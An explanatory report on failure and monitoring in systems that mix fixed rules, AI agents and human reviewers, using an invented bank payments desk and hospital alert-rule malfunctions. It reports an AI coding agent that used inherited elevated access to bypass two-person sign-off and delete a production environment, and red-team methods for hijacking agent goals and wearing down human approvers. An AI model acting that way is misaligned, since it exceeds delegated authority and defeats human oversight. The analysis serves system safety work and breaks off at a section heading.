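# How decision systems that combine fixed rules, AI agents and people fail, and how to monitor each part

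## The parts of a mixed decision system

In a mixed decision system, fixed rules, AI agents and people each settle part of one decision. Banks use them to stop fraud and find money laundering. A fixed rule is an explicit condition, threshold or policy that stays the same until someone edits it, such as "block any payment to an account on the fraud list". An AI agent is an AI system that works through a task in several steps and takes actions along the way, such as searching records, whereas a simpler AI tool returns one answer to one question. The human decision-maker approves, rejects, corrects or stops what the rules or the agent propose. An override is a human decision that replaces the output of the rules or the agent.

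In *Ironies of Automation*, the classic account of what happens to the people in such systems, Bainbridge (1983) drew on process plants and aircraft cockpits to argue that automation can make the operator's job harder. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong. But skills fade without use, so a once experienced operator who now only watches may take over with a beginner's skill, when something unusual has happened and the work needs more skill than average. The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing.

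Watching an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Requiring a written log does not fix this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The company also asks the operator to check a computer that it installed because the computer does the job better. If the computer weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, the person cannot follow its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Her paper reports no experiment of its own, and how well its argument applies to a bank depends on how closely the bank's staff resemble plant operators.

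The payments industry met its own version of the problem early. By 1988 American Express was using an expert system to help with credit authorisations. Human-factors researchers later divided automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, and *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) applies this scheme to agents. Generative AI then moved many office workers from producing text to checking it, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites work by Simkute and colleagues that finds Bainbridge's ironies there too. Agents can also take actions, which banks want. Stephanie Ferris, chief executive of the banking-software company FIS, said in May 2026 that "Every bank in the world wants AI that acts, not just assists." But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and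 Passi, 2026) points out that the overseer of an older system checked a single output, such as a risk score, while the overseer of an agent faces a stream of plans, searches and intermediate results that arrives faster than anyone can review it.

### The payments desk

As an example, an invented payments desk handles 10,000 payments a day, 100 of them fraudulent. This 1% fraud rate is high, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. For comparison, Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, used simulated mobile payments of which 0.129% were fraudulent.

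At 11:40 a customer orders a payment of £2,400 to an account she has never paid before. The fixed rules check the payment first, using only the amount, the time, the device, whether the customer has paid this account before, and whether the account is on the fraud list. One rule blocks payments to listed accounts. Another allows payments under £200 and payments to accounts the customer has paid before. Payments that match neither rule, including this one, go to the AI agent.

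The agent receives the payment, the reason for the referral and a written instruction to find out whether the payment is fraudulent. It can search the customer's history, recent logins, the receiving account and similar past cases, in whatever order it chooses. It finds that the receiving account is nine days old and has received money from four unrelated people. The bank allows the agent to release or escalate a payment, but not to block it. The agent escalates this one with a summary, links to the records it used and a recommendation to block.

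The analyst receives that file along with the rest of her queue. She may release the payment, block it, or call the customer first. She calls and learns that the customer is paying a builder whose new bank details came by email. She has seen this fraud before and blocks the payment. The desk keeps a decision record of the inputs, the rule and model versions, each part's output, any override and the times. It learns that the analyst was right only three weeks later, when the builder reports that someone had broken into his email account.

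A hand-off is any point where one part passes a case, a question or control to another. When the agent hands a case to the analyst, she sees only what the agent put in the file, so she does not know what it never looked up.

On an ordinary day the payments divide as follows, with the number of fraudulent ones in brackets.

| Part | Receives | Releases | Blocks | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 10,000 (100) | 9,450 (15) | 50 (45) | 500 (40) |
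| AI agent | 500 (40) | 440 (6) | none | 60 (34) |
| Analyst | 60 (34) | 27 (3) | 33 (31) | none |
| Whole desk | 10,000 (100) | 9,917 (24) | 83 (76) | none |

The agent sits between the rules and the people to reduce the number of cases people must review. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) gives a figure of about 1,066 alerts per 10,000 transactions for a purely rule-based system. It assumes, openly as a hypothetical, that an analyst spends 20 minutes on each alert and has six productive hours in a shift. On those assumptions, 10,000 payments a day would occupy about 59 analysts. The invented desk's rules are more selective, but its 500 referrals would still need 28 analysts, compared with four for the 60 escalated cases.

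Most of those referrals waste someone's time, because 460 of the 500 (92%) are false positives. That share is realistic. The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (2026) cites an industry estimate of 90% to 95% for anti-money-laundering work.

An agent that saves labour may not improve decisions. Sharma built an agent much like the desk's to review payments after a classifier, a statistical model, had scored them for fraud. Before giving a verdict, the agent could look up the transaction, the classifier's score and the reasons for it, the surrounding accounts and comparable past cases. On a balanced sample of uncertain cases, the agent was right 65.0% of the time, compared with 71.7% for applying a threshold to the classifier's score. When the two disagreed, the agent usually replaced a correct decision with a wrong one, and it gave a coherent written rationale each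 time. Sharma tested one agent on one simulated dataset, so the result is little guide to what better agents can do. But it shows why a bank should compare the desk's decisions with and without its agent, and why an analyst cannot treat a well-argued file as proof.

Real desks have more layers than the invented one. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) describe five, modelled on an industrial partner's system: the terminal that checks the PIN and the balance, rules that block, rules that assign a risk score, a statistical model, and human investigators. In their example of a scoring rule, a card used on two continents within an hour gets a fraud score of 0.95. A payment that clears their blocking rules goes through at once and the later layers look for fraud after authorisation, whereas the invented desk holds the payment until the last part has decided.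 The analyst's choices also differ in money-laundering work, where *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) lists explaining the alert as benign, continuing to monitor, or opening a case for deeper investigation.

### Errors, failures and harms

An error is a single wrong output. A false alarm is an error that treats a genuine payment as suspect, and a miss is an error that lets a fraudulent one through. The number of errors depends on whether we count the outputs of the whole desk or of one part. Over the whole day, the desk wrongly blocks 7 genuine payments and misses 24 frauds. The rules alone produce 465 false alarms (460 referrals and 5 blocks), nearly all of which the agent and the analyst correct. With 31 final errors, the desk is correct on 99.69% of payments, but a desk that released every payment would already be correct on 99%.

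A part, or the whole desk, fails when it stops meeting the bank's standard for its job. A few errors a day are not necessarily a failure. If misses rise from 24 to 40 and stay there because fraudsters have learned to keep their payments under £200, the desk has failed, even though every rule still runs as written.

Harm is the loss somebody suffers, such as stolen savings or rent that does not arrive. Harm and error do not always occur together. After a fraudulent payment goes through, another bank may freeze the money and send it back. A genuine payment that the analyst correctly releases after a day's wait may still reach the landlord too late.

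Counting errors requires outcome labels, which record whether each decision turned out to be right. Labels are scarce, and many arrive late. In the card system of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, investigators get some labels quickly by phoning cardholders, but they have time to check only a few alerts. Other labels come from customers who dispute a charge, sometimes long afterwards. Any transaction that nobody disputes within a set period, for instance a month, counts as genuine by default, so a fraud that the customer never notices is recorded as a correct decision. When a payment is wrongly blocked, the error may come to light only if the customer complains. A real desk could not fill in the bracketed figures in the table on the day itself, and it would never learn some of them.

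### How each part changes

A rule stays the same until somebody edits it, even as customers and fraudsters change what they do. In the card system, the investigators themselves add rules against new frauds and remove rules that raise too many false alarms.

An agent's behaviour can change even if its underlying model stays the same, because it also depends on the agent's instructions, its memory (what it has stored from earlier work) and its context (the information it has in the current case). This happened to Claude Code, a programming agent, in spring 2026. On 4 March, its maker lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. An update on 26 March was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour, but a bug repeated the clearing at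 every later turn, which made the agent seem forgetful. An instruction added on 16 April to be less wordy made its code worse. Willison (2026) noted in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the models themselves did not cause the problems.

Anthropic reported that the complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation, and that its own tests did not initially reproduce the problems. InfoQ (2026) attributes this to staff using different builds from the public, a bug that appeared only in stale sessions, and tests too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. A bank that rents its agent from a supplier could have the same problems, and the same difficulty detecting them, without having changed anything itself.

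People change with experience, workload and trust, and no version number marks the change. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 paper by Sinaiko in which operators let the computer do most of the work when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. Mitchell and colleagues describe something like the reverse among users of agents, who tire of repeated requests for approval and stop looking closely at what they approve. On a busy afternoon, the analyst might therefore override more or less often. People can also trust a machine too much (automation bias, or accepting its output without the scrutiny it needs) or too little (algorithm aversion, or rejecting output they would accept from a person).

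These differences determine what the bank has to monitor. A rule gives the same output for the same input, so if its firing rate (the number of times it triggers in a given period) changes and nobody has edited it, the payments have changed. With an agent, a drop in escalations from 60 a day to 40 may come from the payments or from the agent itself. To tell which, the bank has to log every change to the agent's version and instructions and re-run a fixed set of old cases. An analyst would recognise old cases, so the bank can instead mix seeded cases, which are test cases with a known right answer, in with her real ones and read the results alongside her workload.

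*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring in general as signal detection, in which the overseer must have access to a cue, notice it and interpret it correctly. A dashboard that mainly shows how often rules fire gives the overseer no cue that an analyst has stopped reading the files.

### Three degrees of human involvement

"Human in the loop", the usual phrase for systems with a person in them, covers very different jobs. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reserves it for people who take an active part in the system's operation. A human on the loop supervises and steps in when necessary, and a system with the human out of the loop runs without direct intervention. For the payments desk, it is more useful to ask what the person can do to a given payment.

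In some systems, a person decides every case. One example is the anti-money-laundering agent that FIS put on sale in October 2026. The Paypers reports that all its outputs are recommendations and that an analyst must confirm each case before it closes. On the invented desk, the analyst decides only the 60 escalated payments. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes systems in which a person checks each output, systems in which a router assigns each case to a person or a machine, and systems in which the two take turns. The desk is closest to the router design, and the agent is part of the router because it chooses which of the 500 referred payments a person sees.

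A second kind of overseer can only stop the process. The desk's manager can switch the agent off but cannot make it reach a different decision on a payment. Chiodo and colleagues define these roles formally using computability theory and illustrate the limit with a route planner. A driver who chooses among several routes influences where the route goes, but one who can only accept or refuse a single route does not. By that test, a person who clicks "approve" on every case may still only be able to stop the process, if refusing produces no alternative.

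Other people review decisions afterwards. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects a single output before it does damage, from systemic oversight, which looks at aggregate results over days or weeks and leads to retraining or redesign. Systemic oversight protects future customers but comes too late for the present one. Outsiders may find it hard to tell which arrangement a bank has. Starling Bank's agent investigates an alert and issues a decision within 17 seconds, but the extent of human review is not public, according to The Paypers' *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts* (2026).

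Bainbridge's warning about attention applies more to the reviewer than to the desk's analyst. More than half of the payments that reach the analyst are fraudulent, so she has plenty to notice. A reviewer who reads a random 50 of the 440 payments the agent released that day will find no fraud about half the time, so the job is much closer to that of an operator watching a dial that hardly moves.

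## How failures are classified

A reviewer who finds a fraud among the payments the agent released has to record what went wrong, and a single fraud may have more than one explanation. The agent may have skipped a search, the rules may have attached the wrong reason to the referral, or a manager may have told the agent to escalate less because the analyst could not keep up. The explanation the reviewer records determines what the bank repairs.

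Researchers have classified failures using different sources: advice sessions with start-ups, press reports, staged attacks, logs of agents at work, and diagrams that engineers draw before anything goes wrong. They also count different things, so the most common type of failure in one list may be missing from another.

### What the person can change

Chiodo and colleagues start from the human's power over the outcome, which they define using the oracle machine from computability theory, the mathematical study of what programs can compute. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, ask an outside source (the oracle) a question and continue with the answer. The theory does not depend on how the oracle finds its answers. Chiodo and colleagues treat the human as the oracle because designers give people the questions they could not program a machine to answer. These are much the same leftover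 tasks that Bainbridge described.

A "real query" is a question whose answer changes which final outputs are still possible. The power to halt the program does not count. In trivial monitoring, the person gets no real queries, like the desk's manager. In endpoint action, the person gets exactly one, at the end, and the answer is the output. The analyst does this when she releases or blocks an escalated payment. In involved interaction, the person gets several real queries, possibly with no limit fixed in advance. The desk would work this way if the agent asked the analyst whether a builder's invoice looked normal, searched again based on her reply, and then asked her a question that depended on what it found.

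The definitions don't account for human limits, as Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge. Formally, answering 20 yes-or-no questions fixed in advance is roughly equivalent to choosing one option from a list of 2^20 (1,048,576), even though a person can answer 20 questions but could never read a list that long.

Their taxonomy of failures has five categories, ordered from the purely technical to the social:

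- **Machine:** for example, a biased output or an input the designers did not expect.
- **Process and workflow:** for example, too little time to react.
- **Human–machine interface:** for example, an incomplete message, such as the 2019 alarm at Notre-Dame that read "fire" without giving the exact place.
- **Human:** for example, fatigue, automation bias or lack of courage.
- **Outside circumstances:** for example, unreasonable laws or political pressure.

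Chiodo and colleagues expect failures to differ by setup. People who only monitor are especially likely to tire, trust the machine too much or hesitate to stop it. With endpoint action, everything depends on one judgement, which a confusing screen or a late notification can ruin. Involved interaction gives the person the most power, but it can also blur roles and hide the fact that many small answers barely change the result.

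The categories grew out of ethics consultations that one of the authors gave to more than 25 AI start-ups between 2020 and 2022, plus workshops at three other companies. The developers understood technical failures well but repeatedly dismissed other problems as human error and therefore not their responsibility. Chiodo and colleagues responded by splitting "human error" into finer categories and comparing the result with published research. The categories are a useful checklist for designers, but there are no counts of the failures in each one, so a bank cannot use them to decide which category deserves the most attention.

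Chiodo and colleagues' analysis of a fatal crash in March 2018 shows how much the categories overlap. An Uber test car was driving itself, with an employee at the wheel to intervene. The software detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, spent 4.1 seconds misclassifying the pedestrian, and warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, which is roughly human reaction time. The driver had been looking down, allegedly at a phone. Chiodo and colleagues find failures in all five categories. Under the fifth, outside circumstances, they include the law's failure to hold Uber accountable. That failure came after the crash, so the category mixes causes with consequences.

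### Incidents in the public record

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched 3,754 records from two public databases of reported AI incidents by product name, tag and title. This gave 979 candidates, or 950 without duplicates. They read the underlying reports and excluded 255 cases that involved no real agent, no actual failure, or no failure between an agent and the people using or encountering it, which left 695 incidents.

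The team developed its failure modes from the incidents themselves, revising the definitions over more than 16 rounds. To test them, two authors independently coded 139 incidents. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when coders agree perfectly, ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 for the failure modes. It was 0.95 for the agent's level of autonomy. Autonomy is low when the user takes part in each contribution the agent makes, and high when the agent acts on its own between points of human involvement. The team coded 453 incidents (65%) as low and 242 (35%) as high.

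| Stage | Failure mode | Incidents | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role: users do not know they face an AI, or in what role | 88 | 63 | 25 |
| | Unclear provenance: users cannot tell where information came from | 224 | 184 | 40 |
| | Limited visibility: users cannot see what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 | 19 |
| | Insufficient control: users cannot easily pause or constrain it | 81 | 45 | 36 |
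| | Boundary violation: the agent does more than users delegated | 261 | 170 | 91 |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected before it affects later actions or people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| | No timely intervention: users see the failure too late to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| | Intervention or handoff failure: an attempt to regain control fails | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| | No effective repair: users cannot undo or correct the result | 42 | 22 | 20 |
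| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | 56 | 43 | 13 |
| | Overextension of delegated authority | 44 | 16 | 28 |
| | Unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency | 54 | 49 | 5 |

One incident can show several modes, so the 695 incidents carry 1,142 labels.

Every failure mode occurs at both low and high autonomy, but its form changes. When repair fails at low autonomy, the problem is usually something the system wrote, such as a false claim about a person. At high autonomy it is something the agent did, and undoing it may require data that the agent has deleted. If the desk's agent misreads the age of a receiving account but escalates the payment, the analyst may spot the mistake in the file, whereas if the agent releases the payment, the money is sent. Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how an organisation sets up the agent as well as on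 the model.

The payments example supports that conclusion, but the finding that no failure mode is confined to one level of autonomy is weaker than it appears. Two-thirds of the incidents the team used to build its categories involved low autonomy, and the team acknowledges that a collection made up mostly of incidents with autonomous agents might have produced different categories. The incidents span 2016 to 2026, and those involving high autonomy are concentrated in the later years, so the comparison is partly between older and newer systems. The "high" level also includes both agents whose plans the user approves beforehand and agents that report only when they have finished.

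The counts do not show how common each mode is in use, because the databases do not record how often people used agents without trouble. They hold only public cases, so they probably favour severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language news, and they rarely include failures that companies caught internally. Even the 152 "undetected" failures were eventually detected by somebody. In a random sample of 280 records that the search had passed over, the team found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed about 230 incidents in all. All 23 fitted the existing modes, so the list of modes is more reliable than the counts.

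### Staged attacks and logged runs

Security teams use threat modelling to work out how a system could fail before anyone is hurt. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) introduced a taxonomy by its AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. The team drew on its own tests, a company-wide review and interviews with outside practitioners. The taxonomy separates security failures, such as an attacker changing what an agent is trying to do, from safety failures, such as serving some users worse than others. It also marks each failure as new with agents or already known from other AI systems.

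Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) describes the current version, which adds seven failure modes and draws on a year of test attacks against deployed agents. In goal hijacking, for instance, instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's goal. In session context contamination, an attacker plants information early in a session that biases later steps, although no single step looks wrong. Testers most consistently exploited an older failure mode, bypassing the human in the loop. They wore people down with requests for consent, or split a harmful action into steps that did not clearly need review.

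Wang and colleagues object that Microsoft's taxonomy lists anticipated failures instead of observed ones. This objection applies to much of the 2025 version, which they cite, but less to the new one. But the testers chose what to attack, and Microsoft reports frequencies as "high" or "very high", without figures. The testers' results show which defences fail under attack, but are little help in estimating how often agents fail when nobody is attacking them.

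*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces the main classification of failures among agents, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). It would apply to the payments desk if the bank split the agent's work among several agents, with one searching logins, another checking the receiving account and a third writing the file. Six experts identified 14 failure modes by reading 150 traces, which are complete logs of runs and averaged more than 15,000 lines each. Three annotators who applied these modes agreed with a kappa of 0.88. OpenAI's o1 language model then did most of the labelling for a set of 1,642 traces from seven systems. In a comparison, it found 77% of the failures that human experts had marked.

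About 44% of the recorded failures were system design issues, such as repeating steps or not recognising that a task was complete. Another 32% were misalignment between agents, such as withholding information or not asking for clarification, and 24% were failures to verify the result. These figures are shares of all recorded failures, so they don't show what proportion of runs each type affected. Cemri and colleagues raised one system's success rate by up to 15.6% by changing its design while keeping the same model, which supports their view that better models alone will not remove these failures. But they studied models from the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation, so the percentages are a poor guide to agents in late 2026.

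Later work has found limits to MAST's categories. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to newer models and found step repetition in 71% of Gemini 3 Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones, so repetition may simply be part of exploring a problem. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave several language models the same outputs and definitions of failure, and they still disagreed about the finer categories. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one of the three failures examined did not fit any single MAST category cleanly. MAST also doesn't cover failures by people, such as an analyst approving a bad file.

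### Working backwards from the losses

Those lists all start from failures that somebody has observed, provoked or foreseen, whereas System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method, starts from the losses that people want to prevent. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) describes four steps: define the losses and the hazards that lead to them, draw the system as control loops, identify unsafe control actions, and work out why each might occur.

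The payments desk has at least two losses to prevent. A customer may lose money to a fraudster or suffer because a genuine payment arrives late. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. The desk's hazards are that a fraudulent payment leaves the bank (H1) and that a genuine payment stays on hold past its due time (H2). H1 does not always end in a loss, but the desk cannot control what happens once the money has left. "The analyst is distracted" is a possible cause, not a hazard. Leveson and Thomas warn that engineers who name causes at this stage easily overlook other causes.

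In a control loop, a controller acts on a process and receives feedback about it. The process here is the flow of money out of customers' accounts. The rules can release, hold or block a payment. The agent can end the hold or pass the payment to the analyst, who can end the hold or block the payment. Above them, the manager can switch the agent off. As feedback, the agent receives search results, the analyst receives the agent's file, and the manager receives outcome labels weeks later. Each controller also has a process model, its current picture of the payment, and may act unsafely if that picture is wrong.

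A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The hold on a payment illustrates all of them.

| How the action is unsafe | Example at the payments desk | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The rules do not hold a £190 payment to a fraudster, because it is under £200 | H1 |
| Provided | The rules hold a genuine deposit on a flat on the day it is due | H2 |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The payment system applies the hold after sending the money | H1 |
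| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The agent ends the hold on a fraudulent payment before checking the receiving account | H1 |

A full entry also states the context, because in other circumstances holding a payment is exactly what the desk should do.

The last step is to look for causes. Suppose the agent's search of the receiving account times out and the search tool returns an empty list. The agent treats the empty list as a clean record and ends the hold. The tool worked as designed, and the agent followed its instruction to release payments to accounts with clean records. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that a loss can follow even when every component in a loop operates properly. Engineers also consider safe actions that have no effect, such as a block that the analyst orders but the payment system never carries out.

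Engineers can turn a hazard into a requirement by stating the condition that would prevent it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) does this for advanced AI and concludes that safeguards must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. A bank that gives its agent new powers but keeps the old checks may break that requirement before any payment goes wrong.

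STPA can therefore reveal a failure that no incident database contains, but it does not show how often that failure will happen. The result also depends on what the engineers include in the diagram. If they omit the manager's instruction to escalate less often, they may never consider how it affects the agent's decisions.

### Sorting failures by location

To decide what to monitor, a bank needs to know where failures arise. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) links MAST's three failure categories to places to put checks: the instructions for each agent, the hand-offs between agents, and the criteria for accepting the final result. A mixed decision system also includes rules and people, and faces outside pressures. Its failures can be sorted into five locations.

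| Location | What goes wrong | Example at the payments desk | Related categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | The condition is wrong or no longer suits the cases it meets | Fraudsters keep their payments under £200 | Machine (Chiodo) |
| Agent | The agent does its task badly or does something else | It releases a payment without checking the receiving account | Boundary violation and drift (Wang); goal hijacking (Microsoft) |
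| Person | Someone accepts a wrong proposal or overrules a right one | The analyst approves a release after reading only the summary | Human (Chiodo); dependency (Wang) |
| Hand-off | A case, question or control arrives incomplete, late or with the wrong authority | The agent's file omits a search that failed | Interface and workflow (Chiodo); misalignment between agents (MAST) |
| Surroundings | Outside conditions change or put pressure on the system | Staff cuts leave the analyst with more files than she can read | Outside circumstances (Chiodo) |

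Fixed rules get the least attention in these classifications, although other researchers have catalogued how alert rules in hospital software malfunction.

Where a failure occurs does not show how serious it is, so the bank has to record severity separately. If it only counted failures, it would rank ten late payments above one emptied savings account. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* ranks the need for monitoring by the stakes of an action, whether anyone can reverse it, and what the agent's design enables it to do. It lists financial transactions as irreversible. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) likewise measures how often agents break constraints separately from how much harm the violations do.

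Some failures can be classified under two locations. In December 2025, according to Wang and colleagues, Amazon assigned its coding agent Kiro to fix a bug. The agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the two-person sign-off normally required for production changes. It decided to delete and recreate the environment, and an Amazon cloud service in mainland China went offline for about 13 hours. The agent failed when it made that destructive choice, but the hand-off had also failed because it passed on the engineer's authority along with the task. Wang and colleagues classify the incident as overextension of delegated authority, which emphasises the hand-off.

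The reviewer can test each location by asking whether a change there alone would probably have prevented the harm. A less drastic repair by the agent would have avoided the outage. Narrower access very likely would have too, because a second person would have had to approve the deletion. The reviewer should therefore record both locations but count one failure. If the company can fix only one at first, it should start with the hand-off, because narrower access would also guard against other destructive choices, including those of the agent's next version. Correcting this one choice might prevent only a repeat of the same mistake.

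## How fixed rules go out of date, and how to watch them

A fixed rule can go wrong in five ways: the conditions it was written for change, another system changes a code or data format the rule depends on, a law or internal policy changes, an edit or software upgrade breaks the rule, or the rule was wrong from the day it went live.

The best measurements come from hospitals. Their electronic record systems contain hundreds of rules that check a patient's record and show staff an alert, such as a reminder to order a blood test. The systems log every alert, so researchers can look back over several years and find the day a rule's behaviour changed.

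| Cause | In a hospital | At the payments desk |
|---|---|---|
| The world changes | A drug for giving up smoking also goes on sale as a treatment for dry eyes | Fraudsters keep their payments under £200 |
| An upstream code or format changes | The hospital gives a heart drug a new code number | The bank's app starts sending device names in a new format |
| Law or policy changes | The hospital stops requiring everyone to wear a mask | A new law shortens the time a bank may hold a payment |
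| An edit or upgrade breaks the rule | An analyst adds two empty conditions to the wrong rule | An analyst types £2,000 instead of £200 |
| The rule was wrong from the start | An analyst enters 10 instead of 16 as the lowest age for a test | The rule treats every joint account as a new account |

The causes overlap, but different people can prevent each one. The analysts who maintain the rules make the bad edits. A pharmacist or laboratory manager who changes a code may not know that a rule depends on it.

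### When another system changes a code

In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) traced four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital. One involved amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat that often disturbs the thyroid. A rule reminded doctors to order a thyroid test for any patient who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. In November 2009 the hospital changed the drug's internal code from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule, which still checked for code 40.

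At first the change had no visible effect. Patients already taking amiodarone kept the old code, so the alert still fired for them. New patients had the new code, but the alert would not have fired for them in their first year anyway. After that, the firing rate fell slowly as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and new patients started it. Wright found the fault by chance in February 2013, when he tried to demonstrate the alert and it did not appear. The hospital fixed the rule the next day.

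To estimate how many alerts were missing, the team fitted a linear model to the periods when the rule worked, allowing for the long-term trend and for quieter weekends. The model predicted 33,293 alerts over the faulty period, but the rule fired 23,519 times, leaving 9,774 alerts missing, or 29% of the expected number. One patient can trigger the same alert several times, so fewer than 9,774 patients went without a reminder.

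An upstream fault can also make a rule fire too often. Another Boston rule recommended a drug such as aspirin to patients with coronary artery disease who were not already taking one. It relied on a separate service to identify which drugs counted. After a server restart, a database fault made that service report that no drugs counted, so the alert fired for every patient with the disease. It fired 94,343 times in 19 days, instead of the expected 24,751.

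A rule can go out of date even when nobody changes an existing code. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions, including one in an alert for smokers who were not taking any drug to help them stop. The rule's list of such drugs covered every product containing varenicline. In 2021 the US regulator approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes, and the drug database automatically added it to the list. The alert then stopped firing for smokers who used the spray but took nothing to help them stop. One of the researchers found the error after seeing an advertisement for the spray on Facebook.

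### How common each cause is

*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (2018) analyses 68 malfunctions from 14 US sites, the largest collection of such failures. Wright, Ai and colleagues found them through interviews, a survey, logs of when alerts fired, and the comments staff typed when they dismissed an alert. Their ten types of cause fit into the five groups as follows.

| Cause | Malfunctions | Types included |
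|---|---|---|
| The world changes | 0 | None |
| An upstream code, format or service changes | 20 | New codes or terms (10), new values or units (6), failures of outside services (4) |
| Law or policy changes | 0 | None |
| An edit, upgrade or move breaks the rule | 20 | Defects in the record software (10), moves between computer environments (7), rules switched on or off by mistake (2), edits to a shared component (1) |
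| The design or build was wrong | 28 | Build errors (14), design errors (11), text that did not match the logic (3) |

The two zeros follow from the definition Wright and colleagues used, which counted an alert as malfunctioning if it did not work "as designed or expected". A rule that still works as designed after the world or a policy has changed may never be included in such a collection, however much trouble it causes.

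The collection also can't show how often rules fail, because it contains only failures. The 2016 study included a survey of chief medical information officers, the executives responsible for a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 (93%) had seen at least one malfunction at their organisation, and 19 saw them at least once a year. But the researchers invited replies through a professional mailing list, and people who had dealt with malfunctions had more reason to answer. The survey is good evidence that Boston was not unusual, but 93% is not a reliable estimate for hospitals in general.

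*Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) comes closer to giving a malfunction rate. The team charted how often each of 226 rules fired at a hospital in Portland, Oregon, over about five years. This covered 8,300 "alert-months", where one alert-month is one rule active for one month. An expert reviewed every chart and picked out 21 rules whose firing had changed suspiciously. Four had malfunctioned, eight had changed for good reasons, and the team could not explain the other nine.

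Four malfunctions in 8,300 alert-months works out to about 1.2 a year for a hospital with 200 rules. If all nine unexplained cases were also malfunctions, the rate would be about 3.8 a year. Even that may be too low, because the team did not investigate rules whose charts looked normal.

### Rules that fall silent and rules that fire too often

Of the 68 malfunctions in the taxonomy, 33 made a rule fire when it should not have, and 18 stopped a rule from firing when it should have. In another 14, the alert appeared at the right time but with the wrong text or the wrong suggested action, and three slowed the record system. Missing alerts are probably undercounted, because users reported 37 of the 68 malfunctions and people are much more likely to notice a wrong alert than a missing one.

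In one of the Boston cases, a software upgrade that the hospital considered low-risk set off reminders across the whole system. One healthy two-month-old boy's record showed reminders for a mammogram, a cervical smear and a cholesterol test. Alerts fired 1.24 million times, about 860,000 more than expected, and many users complained immediately.

By contrast, an alert to test two-year-olds for lead did not fire for much of an 850-day fault, although Massachusetts law requires regular lead testing of children. Somebody had added conditions on sex and smoking status to the rule without specifying which values should match. The software treated an empty condition as false, so the rule could never fire. Wright and colleagues think an analyst may have meant to edit a different rule. They estimate that the fault prevented 176,708 alerts, about 208 a day. The team found it only because the amiodarone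 case had prompted them to chart all 201 active alerts.

In Portland, neither users nor analysts had noticed any of the four malfunctions before the study. Three of them had silenced a rule partly or completely:

- A routine update to the drug list replaced a dummy entry for a blood thinner with the real one. The rule checked only for the dummy entry, and its firings fell from between 60 and 100 a month to fewer than 10.
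- Analysts switched off a flu-vaccination alert after each season and had to remember to switch it on again. In two seasons nobody did.
- An alert about missing height measurements, which staff need to calculate chemotherapy doses, applied to one department. The hospital retired that department's entry in the software, and the alert stopped.

The fourth rule at least doubled its firing rate on the day of an edit that should have reduced it. Nobody could explain why.

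At the payments desk, whether people notice that a rule has stopped working depends on what the rule does. If the rule that allows small and familiar payments stopped working, the agent would receive 9,450 extra payments a day and everyone would notice. The desk would have slightly less work if the rule that blocks payments to listed accounts failed. Some of the 45 frauds that rule normally blocks each day would go through, and the bank would learn of them when victims complained. The bank therefore needs automatic monitoring most for rules that can stop working without inconveniencing anyone at the time.

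### When a policy changes and the rule does not

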